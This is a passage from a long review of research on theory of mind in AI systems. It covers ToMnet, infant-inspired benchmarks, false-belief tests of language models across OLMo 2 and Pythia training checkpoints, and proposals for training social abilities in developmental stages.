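Suppose Nadia puts her passport in the top drawer of a chest, and her husband moves it to another drawer while she is out. A system that can track knowledge but not belief can tell that Nadia doesn't know where the passport is now, but it has no reason to expect her to open the top drawer in particular.

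If it has to name a drawer anyway, it could choose at random and be right 1/n of the time, where n is the number of drawers. Or it could assume that people who don't know where a thing is will look in the wrong place, as the children in the three-box version of the Maxi task seemed to. It would then choose among the n − 1 drawers that don't contain the passport and be right 1/(n − 1) of the time. In another version of the story, Nadia's husband takes the passport out, looks at it and puts it back in the top drawer. The table shows how often each kind of system would correctly predict that Nadia will open the top drawer.

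| What the system does | Passport moved, 2 drawers | Passport moved, 3 drawers | Passport moved, 5 drawers | Passport put back, 5 drawers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the drawer the passport is in | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Tracks knowledge and guesses if Nadia is ignorant | 50% | 33% | 20% | 20% |
| Tracks knowledge and expects ignorant people to go wrong | 100% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Attributes beliefs, or tracks registrations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

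As in the three-box task, extra locations reveal whether a system tracks only knowledge, but most tests of language models have used two. A researcher who adds locations has to check that the longer stories don't make every question harder. A language model assigns a probability to each drawer, so the researcher can also see whether its prediction is concentrated on the top drawer or spread over several.

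A system that tracks who knows what should be able to learn from someone who has information it lacks. Suppose a model hasn't seen which drawer the passport is in, but has seen that Nadia was watching when her husband put it away. It can't predict which drawer she will open, but once she opens one to fetch the passport, it should conclude that the passport was there. If she hadn't been watching, it should draw no such conclusion. Phillips and colleagues think the ability to track knowledge evolved mainly for learning about the world from others. Tests of AI systems usually give the system all the facts, so they leave out the situation in which knowledge tracking is most useful.

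### ToMnet

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built ToMnet, the best-known early network for modelling other agents, and tested it on agents moving in a grid, without language. One part of the network summarises how an agent behaved in past episodes, such as which coloured object it went for. Another summarises what the agent has done so far in the current episode. A third combines these summaries with the present state of the grid to predict the agent's next move, the objects it will take and the squares it will visit.

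The agents had learned by reinforcement to reach a starred square and then collect a favourite object. In the main experiment on false belief, they could see only the 5 × 5 block of squares around them, but could remember what they had seen. When an agent reached the star, there was a 10% chance that the other objects would instantly swap places. If the swap happened outside the block the agent could see, it carried on as if nothing had changed. ToMnet saw the whole grid, including swaps that the agent missed. It learned from 40 agents and then had to predict the behaviour of 40 others.

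Rabinowitz and colleagues designed a grid version of the false-belief task in which an agent sees its favourite blue object, walks away from it to the star, and then has to go back. They measured how much a swap reduced the probability of turning back:

reduction = (probability without a swap − probability with a swap) / probability without a swap × 100%.

The probability fell sharply when the agent could see that the blue object had gone, and stayed the same when it couldn't. ToMnet predicted this pattern, and the swaps that the agent could see served as a true-belief control. In a wider test on ordinary grids, ToMnet was less exact about the limits of an agent's view and predicted that some swaps out of sight would affect the agent's behaviour.

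To make these predictions, ToMnet had to estimate which squares the agent could see, a simple form of Level 1 perspective taking. It also had to track more than what the agent knew, because a knowledge tracker wouldn't expect an ignorant agent to return to any particular square. A registration would have been enough, since it stores where the agent last encountered the blue object. No test required ToMnet to attribute a belief that a registration couldn't capture.

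ToMnet may have needed even less than that. The formula measures how much a prediction changes, so a network that ignored everything far from the agent would also show no change after a distant swap. It could learn to do this from ordinary episodes, because what an agent can't see doesn't affect its next move. This might explain why ToMnet made much the same predictions when its training had contained no swaps, the result that most surprised the researchers. A better test would use two episodes that end with identical grids and the agent on the same square, but in which the agent had earlier seen the blue object in different places. If ToMnet predicted different moves, it must have kept track of what the agent had seen.

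Other results are harder to explain by a fixed rule about distance. Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained ToMnet on agents with fields of view ranging from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 squares. ToMnet had to infer from an agent's past behaviour how far the agent could see, and adjusted its predictions to match. In a further experiment, the agents learned to report where they thought each object was, and ToMnet learned to predict those reports. It correctly predicted that agents that saw less would make more false reports.

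These predicted reports specify where a mistaken agent wrongly believes something to be, which knowledge tracking alone cannot do. But ToMnet learned to make them by training on the agents' actual reports, a direct record of others' beliefs that children don't have. Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge that this training method probably won't carry over to the real world. And because ToMnet's input always included the whole grid, it never had to model an agent with information that ToMnet lacked.

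Mao and colleagues describe ToMnet+, a later version of ToMnet that infers agents' social relationships from their movements and predicts where an agent wants to go with over 80% accuracy. This result concerns preferences and doesn't show how the network would represent knowledge.

### Tests built from infant experiments

ToMnet was tested on new agents, but its training and test episodes came from the same distribution. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) object in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* that this makes it hard to tell how abstract or flexible the network's understanding is. Using a method from infant research, their benchmark tests models on situations that combine elements of their training in unfamiliar ways.

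In a 1998 experiment by Amanda Woodward, infants of five and nine months watched a hand repeatedly reach for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. The toys then changed places. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball, as though they had expected it to go for the same toy rather than the same place. Gandhi and colleagues turned this into animations of simple shapes moving around a grid. After eight introductory clips, the model has to rate how surprising a test clip is. The implausible ending usually looks more like the earlier clips than the plausible one does, so a model that relies on appearances will rate the plausible ending as more surprising.

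The benchmark tests whether a model expects agents to do five things:

1. go for the objects they have preferred before;
2. have preferences of their own, which may not be shared by another agent;
3. settle for another object when they can't reach their favourite;
4. use a tool, such as a key, only when they need it;
5. take an efficient route.

Deep-learning models of the time failed to reason about goals and preferences in these situations as infants do. Gandhi and colleagues say explicitly that the benchmark doesn't test whether a model understands perception or belief, so it can't show whether tracking knowledge is easier than tracking false belief. But the results show that a network could have trouble with an ability that both may need in practice. Knowing where Nadia thinks her passport is won't help a system predict her behaviour unless it also recognises that she wants the passport.

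A small change to the benchmark could let it test whether models track what an agent knows. In the experiment with six-month-olds, infants did not infer a preference when the person couldn't see one of the objects. An equivalent animation would show an agent repeatedly going to a red square while a wall hides a blue one from it. When the wall comes down, a model that tracks what the agent knew should have no expectation about which square the agent will choose. The benchmark already scores "no expectation" as the right response in some tasks, such as when a new agent appears whose preferences the model hasn't seen.

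*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) instead uses a Bayesian model. Such models start with assumptions about how agents choose and pursue goals, then infer which goals best explain an agent's actions. They can show which assumptions are enough for the task, but because researchers supply those assumptions, they can't show that a network would acquire them through training. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) adapts tasks from developmental psychology for small language models trained mainly on the kind of language children encounter. With such models, researchers could control how often the training text mentions knowing and thinking, and see whether this changes which a model learns to track first, knowledge or false beliefs.

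### From perception to belief in language models

*Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024) uses the same stories to test separately whether a language model can infer what each character perceives and whether it can infer from those perceptions what the character believes. To do this, it adds notes on each character's perceptions to two existing sets of theory-of-mind questions, ToMi and FANToM. Eight leading models of the time were reasonably good at inferring perceptions but struggled to infer beliefs from them.

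Those results fit the order in which children develop these abilities, but the perception step may have been easy partly because Nadia's leaving the room makes it nearly explicit that she missed what happened next. GPT-4 often failed at this step in Pi and colleagues' transparent-container stories, where nobody had left the room.

*Perceptions to Beliefs* also proposes a prompting method called PercepToM, which uses the models' strength at the first step to help with the second. The model first works out who perceived what, and the method then extracts the parts of the text relevant to the character's belief. Nadia's story shows why this should help:

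1. Nadia puts her passport in the top drawer.
2. Nadia goes out.
3. Her husband moves the passport to the bottom drawer.
4. Nadia comes home.

Nadia didn't perceive the third event. If the model removes the sentence describing it, the passport is in the top drawer in the remaining story. This turns a question about a false belief into a question about the facts of a shorter story, which a situation model alone can answer.

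The method divides the problem into steps and tells the model how to combine them, so the result doesn't mean that the model attributed a belief all along and only needed a reminder. The combined system keeps a separate version of events for Nadia, which is close to representing what she takes to be true. But it would go wrong if she misunderstood something she saw. Suppose the story says that a wax apple is on the table and that Nadia, who is hungry, sees it. The filter would keep the sentence about the wax apple because she perceived the apple, even though she may well think it is real.

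### Saying what someone knows and using it

*SimpleToM* (2024) tests whether language models that can state what another person knows also use it to predict and judge that person's behaviour. Its short stories describe everyday situations in which someone lacks some information. For instance, a man in a shop might pick up a sealed bag of flour with weevils inside. A model could be asked whether he knows about the weevils, whether he will pay for the flour or complain to the shop, and whether paying for it was reasonable. The first question is about his mental state, while the other two require the model to apply the answer.

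The leading models of 2024 were much better at stating what was going on in someone's mind than at using that information to predict or judge behaviour, a difference the paper calls a "jarring gap". Their scores also varied greatly between kinds of situation.

Trouble with false belief doesn't seem enough to explain this gap. In Nadia's story, knowing that she is ignorant doesn't tell an observer which drawer she will open. But a buyer who doesn't know about the weevils will normally just pay for the flour, so tracking what he knows should be enough to predict what he does. A model that identifies him as unaware and then predicts that he will complain has failed to use information it already had. OpenAI's o3 had a similar problem in the Director Task. It could identify what a person sees when asked directly, but often failed to use this when interpreting a request.

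Models might also learn how the word "know" works without being able to track what anyone knows. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) tests models on facts, knowledge and belief separately. "Nadia knows that the passport is in the top drawer" implies that the passport is there, but "Nadia thinks that the passport is in the top drawer" does not. A model could learn this difference from the sentences in which the two verbs usually appear. It could then correctly answer whether each sentence implies that the passport is there, but still fail to work out from a story whether Nadia knows where it is, because that requires considering what she saw or heard.

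### Do language models follow the human order?

Like children, the language models of 2024 were better at working out who had perceived an event than at working out the belief that followed from it. De Haan and colleagues have since found that reasoning models cope better with altered false-belief stories, so the gap may have narrowed or closed.

A chimpanzee that goes for food its rival hasn't seen is acting on the rival's ignorance, although it can't say anything about it. Infants may do something similar long before they can answer questions about who knows what. The models in *SimpleToM* did the reverse, answering the question about awareness correctly but then failing to apply the answer. Training on text could easily teach models to state what people know before they can use it, because text contains many such statements, whereas an animal competing for food benefits from another's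 ignorance only if it acts on it.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that larger models did worse on true-belief stories, which also counts against the idea that these models learned to track knowledge first. A system that had done so should do well on those stories, since the character knows where the object is.

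## In what order do these abilities appear during training?

Most of the language models discussed so far had finished training, so their results can't show which ability came first. Finding that out requires checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. *The potential -- and the pitfalls -- of using pre-trained language models* (2025) notes that developers have seldom released them. Most of the available evidence therefore comes from two families of open models, Pythia (2023) and OLMo 2 (2024).

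### One story in four versions

The 192 passages described earlier come from an experiment by a group led by Sean Trott, and three studies from 2026 use them. In one of the 12 stories, David and Marta bring home wine for a party. David puts it in the garage, and Marta later moves it to the fridge. David goes out for snacks either before she moves it or after watching her do it. When he comes back he wants the wine, and the passage stops just before naming a place. The table gives the correct final word.

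| | "David thinks the wine is in the ..." | "David goes to get the wine from the ..." |
|---|---|---|
| David was out when Marta moved the wine | garage | garage |
| David watched Marta move the wine | fridge | fridge |

David goes out in all four versions, so a model can't tell them apart just by noticing that somebody left.

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so researchers can compare the two places without asking a question:

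log-odds = log₂(probability of "garage" / probability of "fridge").

If "garage" has a probability of 40% and "fridge" 10%, the log-odds are log₂ 4 = 2. The log-odds are positive when "garage" is more probable, which is correct if David missed the move, and negative when "fridge" is more probable, which is correct if he saw it. A model that can't distinguish the two cases will get about half of the passages right. Researchers run all the passages on each checkpoint and look for when accuracy rises above 50%.

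Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two continuations of a text suits early checkpoints, which can't yet follow instructions. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, tested OLMo 2 models on where an object in a story ended up. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, improved the models' written answers by up to 52 percentage points, but it did not improve their choice between two continuations and sometimes made it worse. A researcher who looked only at written answers would have concluded that the ability appeared much later than it did.

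### False-belief answers improve late

Rivière and colleagues tested checkpoints of three OLMo 2 models and four Pythia models on the passages. The OLMo 2 models had 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable weights in the network) and trained on 4 to 5 trillion tokens of text. The Pythia models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Neither model size nor a large amount of training text was enough on its own. The Pythia models stayed at chance at every size, and the smallest OLMo 2 model gained little from its 4 trillion tokens. Only OLMo 2 7B and 13B improved, and only towards the end of the main stage of pretraining. By then they had processed orders of magnitude more language than a person encounters in a lifetime.

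The two families also differ in design and training text, so the contrast between them doesn't prove that Pythia needed more text. But this is plausible, because Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 7B needed at least 300 billion tokens, about as many as Pythia was trained on in total, before its accuracy on these passages settled above chance.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 open models from five families after training. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The amount of training text had no significant effect of its own, which fits Rivière and colleagues' results if extra text helps only models that are large enough. The average model got 56.4% of the passages right, the best models (versions of OLMo 2 13B) got 74.5%, and people got 82.7%. Only 14 models gave reliably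 different log-odds depending on whether the character had seen the move.

### Where the wine is, and who moved it

Rivière and colleagues also tested the checkpoints with questions about the facts of each story. OLMo 2 13B learned to identify the object's starting and final locations before it improved on false-belief questions, and it was generally more accurate about the locations. A preference for one location can't explain success on both location questions, because they have opposite answers. This is fairly good evidence that OLMo 2 13B developed a situation model of where things are before it succeeded on false-belief items.

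The results on who did what are harder to interpret. The model learned early to name Marta as the person who moved the wine. But throughout pretraining it also favoured Marta when asked who had first put the wine in the garage, although David had done that. At the final checkpoint, Rivière and colleagues reworded the two questions to use the same verb, and the bias remained. A model that always named Marta would get every question about the second move right, so the early success with Marta doesn't show that the model had linked her to what she did.

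The same model also misjudged what the mover believed. It favoured the garage when the passage ended with "Marta thinks the wine is in the", and the wording affected its answer more than the events of the story did. Rivière and colleagues estimate that the word "thinks" changed the odds by a factor of about nine, while whether David had missed the move changed them by a factor of about two and a half.

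OLMo 2 13B did better on questions about David's beliefs than on questions about what David had done, even though working out what David and Marta each know would seem to require knowing who put the wine where. Either the model found the answers about his beliefs in some other way, or its bias towards answering "Marta" hid information that it had. A researcher could test this by checking whether "David" becomes more probable when the question is about the garage instead of the fridge. If it does, the model distinguishes the two actions even though it gives the wrong name.

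The Pythia models provide better evidence that tracking objects is separable from tracking beliefs. Drożdż and Heilbron tested them on new stories in which characters moved up to four objects between four places. When the models chose between two continuations, accuracy rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion. People averaged 79.3% on a similar forced choice, although they had limited time and did not see the most complicated stories. The models also handled made-up words and objects that didn't belong in the scene, so they weren't relying only on where such things are usually kept.

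Pythia 12B could therefore keep track of moving objects but was at chance on the belief passages. Averaged over its training, it got 34% of the false-belief passages and 64% of the true-belief ones right. So it named the object's real location about two-thirds of the time, whether or not the character knew about the move.

### How "thinks" changes the answer

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested four sizes of OLMo 2 at 50 evenly spaced checkpoints each. This table shows accuracy at the end of pretraining, and each percentage is based on 48 passages.

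| | "goes", missed the move | "goes", saw the move | "thinks", missed the move | "thinks", saw the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 25% | 77% | 29% | 75% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4% | 100% | 56% | 69% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 54% | 90% | 94% | 19% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 83% | 75% | 98% | 35% |

The 7B model nearly always names the object's current location when the passage ends with "goes", and the 13B model nearly always names its original location when the passage ends with "thinks". Someone who tested the 13B model only on false beliefs with the word "thinks" would conclude that it had almost mastered the task.

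Kouwenhoven and colleagues found the same cross-over across the 17 models they tested. The word "thinks" helps models when the character is mistaken and hurts them when the character isn't. In OLMo 2, this pattern developed during pretraining, so post-training can't be its source.

Rivière and colleagues found that the cross-over appeared late in the 13B model's pretraining. Accuracy on true-belief passages with "thinks" suddenly fell at about the same time as accuracy on false-belief passages with "goes" suddenly rose. In both cases, the model had begun to name the original location more often. That tendency would produce both changes even if the model took no more account than before of what the character had seen.

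One way to correct for such a preference is to measure how much more often a model names the original location when the character missed the move than when he saw it. This difference equals the false-belief accuracy plus the true-belief accuracy, minus 100 percentage points, so it is zero for a model that always names the same location.

| | Difference with "goes" | Difference with "thinks" |
|---|---|---|
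| OLMo 2 1B | 2 points | 4 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 points | 25 points |
| OLMo 2 13B | 44 points | 13 points |
| OLMo 2 32B | 58 points | 33 points |

By this measure, the two larger models take account of what the character saw, and they do so better when the passage doesn't mention thinking. Averaged over both endings, the 32B model scores 46 points. The people in Trott's original experiment would score about 65 if their 82.7% accuracy came from equal numbers of true- and false-belief passages.

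Even a large difference doesn't show that a model attributes beliefs, because registration would give the right answer to every passage, and a cue rule might too. When David sees the move, the story says that he "watches" it, and a model could link that word to the new location. In the passages about a man called Ed, the false-belief version says outright that he doesn't see the move.

People are also more likely to name the original location when the passage says "thinks". Trott and colleagues analysed answers from 613 people, who each completed one passage, and found that the verb affected them about as much as it affected the average model. One possible explanation is that "thinks" hints that the belief may be false. Some of the models' true-belief errors could therefore come from a reasonable reading of the sentence, although models do much worse than people on these passages.

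By contrast, what the character saw affected people more than it affected any of the 41 models. Trott and colleagues suggest that a model can learn what "thinks" implies from how writers use the word, but that it may need to track events and who knows about them to work out what David believes.

### Adding and removing "thinks"

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested whether they could cause the cross-over by changing the activations of OLMo 2 7B Instruct, a post-trained version of the 7B model. They did this in three steps:

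1. For 11 of the 12 stories, they recorded the activations at the end of each passage and subtracted those for the "goes" ending from those for the matching "thinks" ending.
2. They combined the differences into a single list of numbers, v, which they call a "think vector".
3. While the model processed the remaining story, they replaced its activations h with h + v or h − v.

The method worked best at layers 10 to 12. Adding the vector to passages ending with "goes" made the model more accurate about mistaken characters and less accurate about informed ones, as if the passage had said "thinks". Subtracting it from passages with "thinks" had the opposite effect. However, adding the vector to false-belief passages that already said "thinks" lowered accuracy, perhaps because the model was already close to its maximum and the addition only disrupted it.

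This is good evidence that something in the model's activations distinguishes the two endings and affects the answer. It is less clear that the meaning of "thinks" is responsible, because one ending also has "in" where the other has "from", and only one describes an action. Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose further tests with verbs such as "believe" and "assume". Another test could end the true-belief passages with "David knows the wine is in the", which has the same grammar but no hint that he is wrong.

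### What changes after pretraining

Post-training changes belief answers more than it changes basic object tracking. Rivière and colleagues found that it clearly improved OLMo 2 13B's accuracy on false-belief passages that used "goes" but hardly changed its accuracy on those that used "thinks".

Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that two parts of post-training, fine-tuning on example answers and training the model to prefer the better of two answers, improved false-belief scores, mostly in the smaller OLMo 2 models. Post-training had little effect on most true-belief scores, but it lowered the 32B model's considerably. The researchers suggest that this model may have learned the general plot of false-belief stories so well that it overlooks details that don't fit.

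Across the 17 models, instruction tuning reduced the cross-over and reasoning training strengthened it. The effect of reasoning training seems to conflict with de Haan and colleagues' finding that reasoning models perform better on altered stories. But Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured only next-word probabilities, so the models apparently could not write out their reasoning before answering.

The unusual format explains little of the instruction-tuned models' difficulty. Trott and colleagues rephrased the same passages as questions and gave them to 21 of these models in the chat format each was trained on. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models didn't improve.

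### From an order to a stage

Checkpoint studies mainly test whether abilities appear in a regular order, not whether one ability requires another. The order they find can depend on how researchers decide when an ability has appeared.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When*, followed nine models through training on 91 simple tasks, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital. The models passed a fixed accuracy threshold on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders. The order was no longer consistent across models when the researchers instead measured the point at which each model reached a given fraction of its own best score on a task.

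The choice of threshold can reverse the order in which two abilities appear. Suppose a model starts improving on locations and beliefs at the same time, and its accuracy rises steadily throughout training, from 50% to 90% on locations and from 50% to 60% on beliefs. If an ability counts as present at 55% accuracy, locations come first, 12.5% of the way through training, and beliefs second, at 50%. But if it counts as present at nine-tenths of its final accuracy, beliefs come first, at 40%, and locations second, at 77.5%.

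This matters for Rivière and colleagues' result, because accuracy on the location questions rose earlier and ended higher. Both tests use the same passages and offer two possible answers, so a difference in chance level can't explain the order. But the location questions may still be easier, since the story names both places directly, while the belief question also requires the model to work out which events David missed.

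Abilities may also appear in a regular order because the training text contains more practice at one than at another. Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared the belief passages with BLiMP, a test in which a model has to prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. OLMo 2 7B scored over 80% on BLiMP within its first 25 billion tokens and stayed there. It needed at least 12 times as much text to settle above chance on the belief passages, and its scores kept fluctuating. (The paper also puts the two milestones at 0.05% and 12.5% of training, a 250-fold difference, but describes the gap as 25-fold.)

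A model may need grammar to understand the stories, but grammar would probably come first even if the two abilities were unrelated. Almost every sentence a model trains on gives it practice at grammar, while few involve somebody who is wrong about where something is.

In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 small copies of GPT-2 from different random starting points. The models learned grammatical skills in a fairly consistent order, and 46 of them learned three kinds of sentence in the same order as children. Evanson and colleagues could not tell whether the earlier kinds came first because they were simpler or because they were more common. *The potential -- and the pitfalls -- of using pre-trained language models* warns that the order in which a developer presents the training text could also affect which skills appear first.

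Evanson and colleagues also found that the models began learning the later skills without first mastering the earlier ones. Across early, middle and late skills, 95% of the tests showed improvement within the first 300 training steps. On the hardest of the three kinds of sentence, the models scored above chance only because matching the verb to the wrong noun often gave the right answer. They failed when the two nouns differed in number. So even when abilities appear in a regular order, one of them can be a shortcut rather than the ability it seems to be.

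OLMo 2's false-belief accuracy seems to have started rising late in training, but the timing is uncertain. Rivière and colleagues chose checkpoints that were further apart later in training, so a gradual change near the end could look sudden. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested every checkpoint of the 7B model and found that its scores varied considerably. A model that guessed would typically score about seven percentage points above or below 50% on 48 passages, so one good checkpoint is weak evidence that the model has gained an ability. Repeating the training from many starting points, as Evanson and colleagues did, would show whether OLMo 2's late improvement is typical.

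A reliable order doesn't establish that one ability depends on another. Liu and colleagues built 38 of their tasks by combining simpler ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals. Models usually learned these combined tasks after their components. But they also learned copying before simple world knowledge, even though knowing a country's capital isn't built from the ability to copy a word.

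The tasks Liu and colleagues describe don't involve other minds, but the wine story could provide a similar series. Researchers could ask a model, in order, where the wine was at each point, which of those moments David witnessed, where the wine was when he last saw it, and where he will look. If it got the last question right at checkpoints where it failed the others, it would probably be using a shortcut.

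### Abilities that nobody has followed through training

No published study appears to track gaze following, joint attention or perspective taking across a model's checkpoints. Existing studies cover the facts of a scene and false beliefs, but omit most of the abilities in between.

For perspective taking, the nearest evidence comes from comparing fully trained vision-language models of different sizes. Gao and colleagues point out that their models succeed with intentions but fail at Level 2 perspective taking, which humans develop much earlier than an understanding of intentions. But a large model isn't a later version of a small one, so this comparison can't show which ability either model acquired first.

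Knowledge tracking would be the easiest of the missing abilities to add. The wine passages already contain the information needed, so researchers could ask the existing OLMo 2 checkpoints whether David saw Marta move the wine and whether he knows where it is. They could also use the text version of the Director Task, if early checkpoints could handle its long list of compartments.

Finding when gaze following in pictures appears would require checkpoints from a vision-language model, and the order of abilities would be harder to interpret. Many such models start from a language model that has already finished pretraining, so they learn from descriptions of people's beliefs long before they are trained on images. If correct answers to false-belief questions appeared before gaze following, the developer's choice of what to train on first could fully explain that order.

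## Does training the earlier abilities first help with the later ones?

Developers choose what a model trains on and when, so they can test directly whether later abilities depend on earlier ones. If working out what someone believes depends on working out what they saw, a model already trained to work out what people see should need fewer examples to learn to attribute beliefs, and it should get worse at attributing beliefs if it loses the earlier ability.

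### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could write thousands of stories like the one about David and the wine, with two sets of questions: whether a character saw the object move, and where he will look for it. Three copies of a small model would train on exactly the same examples, in different orders:

1. seeing first, then belief;
2. belief first, then seeing;
3. both mixed together throughout.

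A fourth copy of the model would train first on unrelated questions about the same stories, such as who spoke last, and then on questions about belief. Without this copy, nobody could tell whether practice on questions about seeing had helped or the model had just got used to the stories. The final test should use situations missing from the training stories, such as a phone call or a glass door, so that the model can't pass by memorising plots.

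Scores at the end of training would be misleading. Networks tend to forget what they practised longest ago, so the copy that finished with belief might do best on belief for that reason alone. A fairer measure would be the number of belief examples each copy needs to reach, say, 80% accuracy. If a copy needs 9,000 after the unrelated questions but only 4,000 after the questions about seeing, practice at seeing has helped by saving 5,000 belief examples. But if that practice took 10,000 examples, a developer who cared only about belief would have done better to train on belief from the start.

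Faster learning would show that the earlier ability helps, but not that the model needs it. To test that, researchers could disable the activations that a trained model uses to answer questions about seeing, and measure how much its accuracy on questions about belief falls. They would also check that disabling an equal number of other activations does less harm. Half of the stories would state what David saw, and the model would have to infer it in the other half. If accuracy fell only when the model had to infer what David saw, its answers about belief would depend on that information, which it could get from either the text or its own inference. If accuracy fell in both halves, the model would be using the same internal representation wherever the information came from.

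### The case for building in stages

The idea of educating a machine like a child is older than any of these models. *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, the first chapter of Cameron Buckner's book *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, opens with Alan Turing's suggestion that programmers should simulate a child's mind and then teach it, instead of trying to simulate an adult's. The seventh chapter applies a similar idea to social understanding, drawing on the eighteenth-century philosophers Adam Smith and Sophie de Grouchy.

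Smith and de Grouchy hold that moral feelings grow out of the empathy young children develop by depending on their caregivers, according to Rushing and Herrmann's (2025) *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*. Buckner suggests building AI systems that acquire moral feelings in a similar way. *Human infants are coupled in dependency with their caregivers*, a set of reading notes on Buckner's book, adds that newborns can't yet tell where their own body ends and the caregiver's begins, so they can share a caregiver's feelings without having to infer them.

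Rushing and Herrmann think the proposal needs more detail before engineers can use it. The proposal, as they describe it, is also more about moral feeling than belief. A system could share people's distress and still wrongly expect Maxi to look in the green cupboard.

Stefik and Price (2024), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, argue more broadly that robots and other embodied systems should start with a few innate abilities and learn the rest by interacting with objects and people. In their example, a toddler sees his father standing at a closet with his arms full of presents, and runs over to open the door. To do this, the toddler has to recognise what his father wants, see that his father has no free hand, and realise that his father will drop the presents if he tries to open the door. Language models learn from text without such experience, and Stefik and Price think this is why the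 models make strange mistakes without detecting them.

They also argue that some abilities depend on others, since a system that never learns to communicate can't acquire what people learn from one another. But they don't recommend teaching one ability at a time. They point out that babies develop many at once, which seems to work better than learning them separately. Their argument therefore supports the mixed version of the experiment at least as well as the staged one.

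The most specific scheme comes from Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, who wants AI systems to understand people's needs as a step towards caring about them. It has five stages:

1. controlling one's own movements and predicting what one will sense;
2. modelling one's body and surroundings;
3. recognising that others have goals, and predicting what one would see from another place;
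4. imitating others and simulating what they will do;
5. sharing others' emotions and understanding their beliefs.

At each stage, the system learns two abilities that then combine. In the third stage, predicting what is visible from a place combines with predicting where someone will go, which is supposed to produce a basic theory of mind. Researchers could test this by training one agent on both abilities and two others on one ability each, then comparing how quickly they learn about belief.

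Hewson supports the link between visual perspective taking and theory of mind partly with evidence that both involve the same brain region, the temporo-parietal junction. This makes it plausible that practising one would help with the other. But the evidence would fit just as well if learning to attribute beliefs helped with perspective taking, or if each ability could develop without the other.

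All three are proposals, and the systems built on these ideas aren't yet capable enough to test them. According to Stefik and Price, as of 2024 developmental AI systems had not surpassed the abilities of children younger than toddlers. Children don't begin to pass false-belief tasks until much later.

### The case for broad training

The main argument against building in stages comes from language models. OLMo 2 13B was trained only on text and has never processed a picture of a face, yet it learned to take some account of what a character in a story had missed. Evanson and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2 without ordering the text by difficulty, and these models also began learning harder grammar before they had mastered easier grammar.

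A defender of stages could reply that these models did learn earlier abilities, but from text rather than images. OLMo 2 13B could answer where objects were before it improved on false-belief questions. The disagreement is then about whether such abilities need separate training or whether a model learns them during general training.

Training related social abilities together has given little support to either side. Adding questions about pairs of people to a vision-language model's training hardly changed how well it followed gaze. Networks that learned to model their own attention became only slightly better at reading others' attention.

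### Is keeping track of facts a prerequisite?

Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explore Theory-of-Mind* that a language model can't keep track of what people believe about a changing world unless it can keep track of the changes themselves, which they call state tracking. Their program, ExploreToM, searches for sequences of events that a particular model gets wrong, then works out the correct answers by following who witnessed each event.

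A question is "interesting" here if its answer depends on which character it is about. If everyone saw the apple go into the fridge, "Where does Anne think the apple is?" has the same answer for every character, so a model can answer it by state tracking alone. Models from 2024 did worse on these state-tracking questions than on the interesting ones. Llama-3.1-70B got 31% of the state-tracking questions and 49% of the interesting ones right, and GPT-4o got 37% and 58%.

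This is odd if state tracking comes first. But the program had selected stories because the models did badly on them, so the scores don't show what the models could do with ordinary stories. The models may have tended to name an old location, which would be right more often when someone had missed a move.

A training experiment by Sclar and colleagues comes closer to testing whether the earlier abilities are prerequisites for the later ones. They trained five versions of a model on 85,000 examples each, varying the share of stories with at least one interesting question from none to all. To do well on ToMi, an existing set of theory-of-mind questions, a model needed as many of these stories as possible. Practice at state tracking did not replace practice with stories in which people believe different things.

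With a fixed number of examples, then, training directly on the later ability worked better. But the experiment changed the mixture of examples, not their order, so it doesn't show whether a model that had first mastered state tracking would have needed fewer stories about belief.

Sclar and colleagues also suggest why models might not get enough practice from ordinary text. When they generated random stories about people entering, leaving and moving objects, at least 78% contained no disagreement about where anything was. If everyday writing is similar, a model can predict most of it by tracking the facts. Stories selected for differences in belief might then teach the later ability faster than additional ordinary text would, without any training in the earlier ones.

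### Training on belief questions directly

Several groups have tried this direct approach. Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B on 79,700 examples from their program. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, a set of questions about what one character thinks another thinks. On FANToM, which uses long conversations, accuracy stayed below 1%. The researchers attribute this to the length of the conversations, because they had trained the model only on short texts.

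Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* The models wrote out their reasoning, and a program rewarded them for a correct answer in the right format. Training included questions about up to three nested beliefs. One model with 7 billion parameters then improved from 18% to 94.5% on questions about four nested beliefs, such as "Where does Oliver think Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is?"

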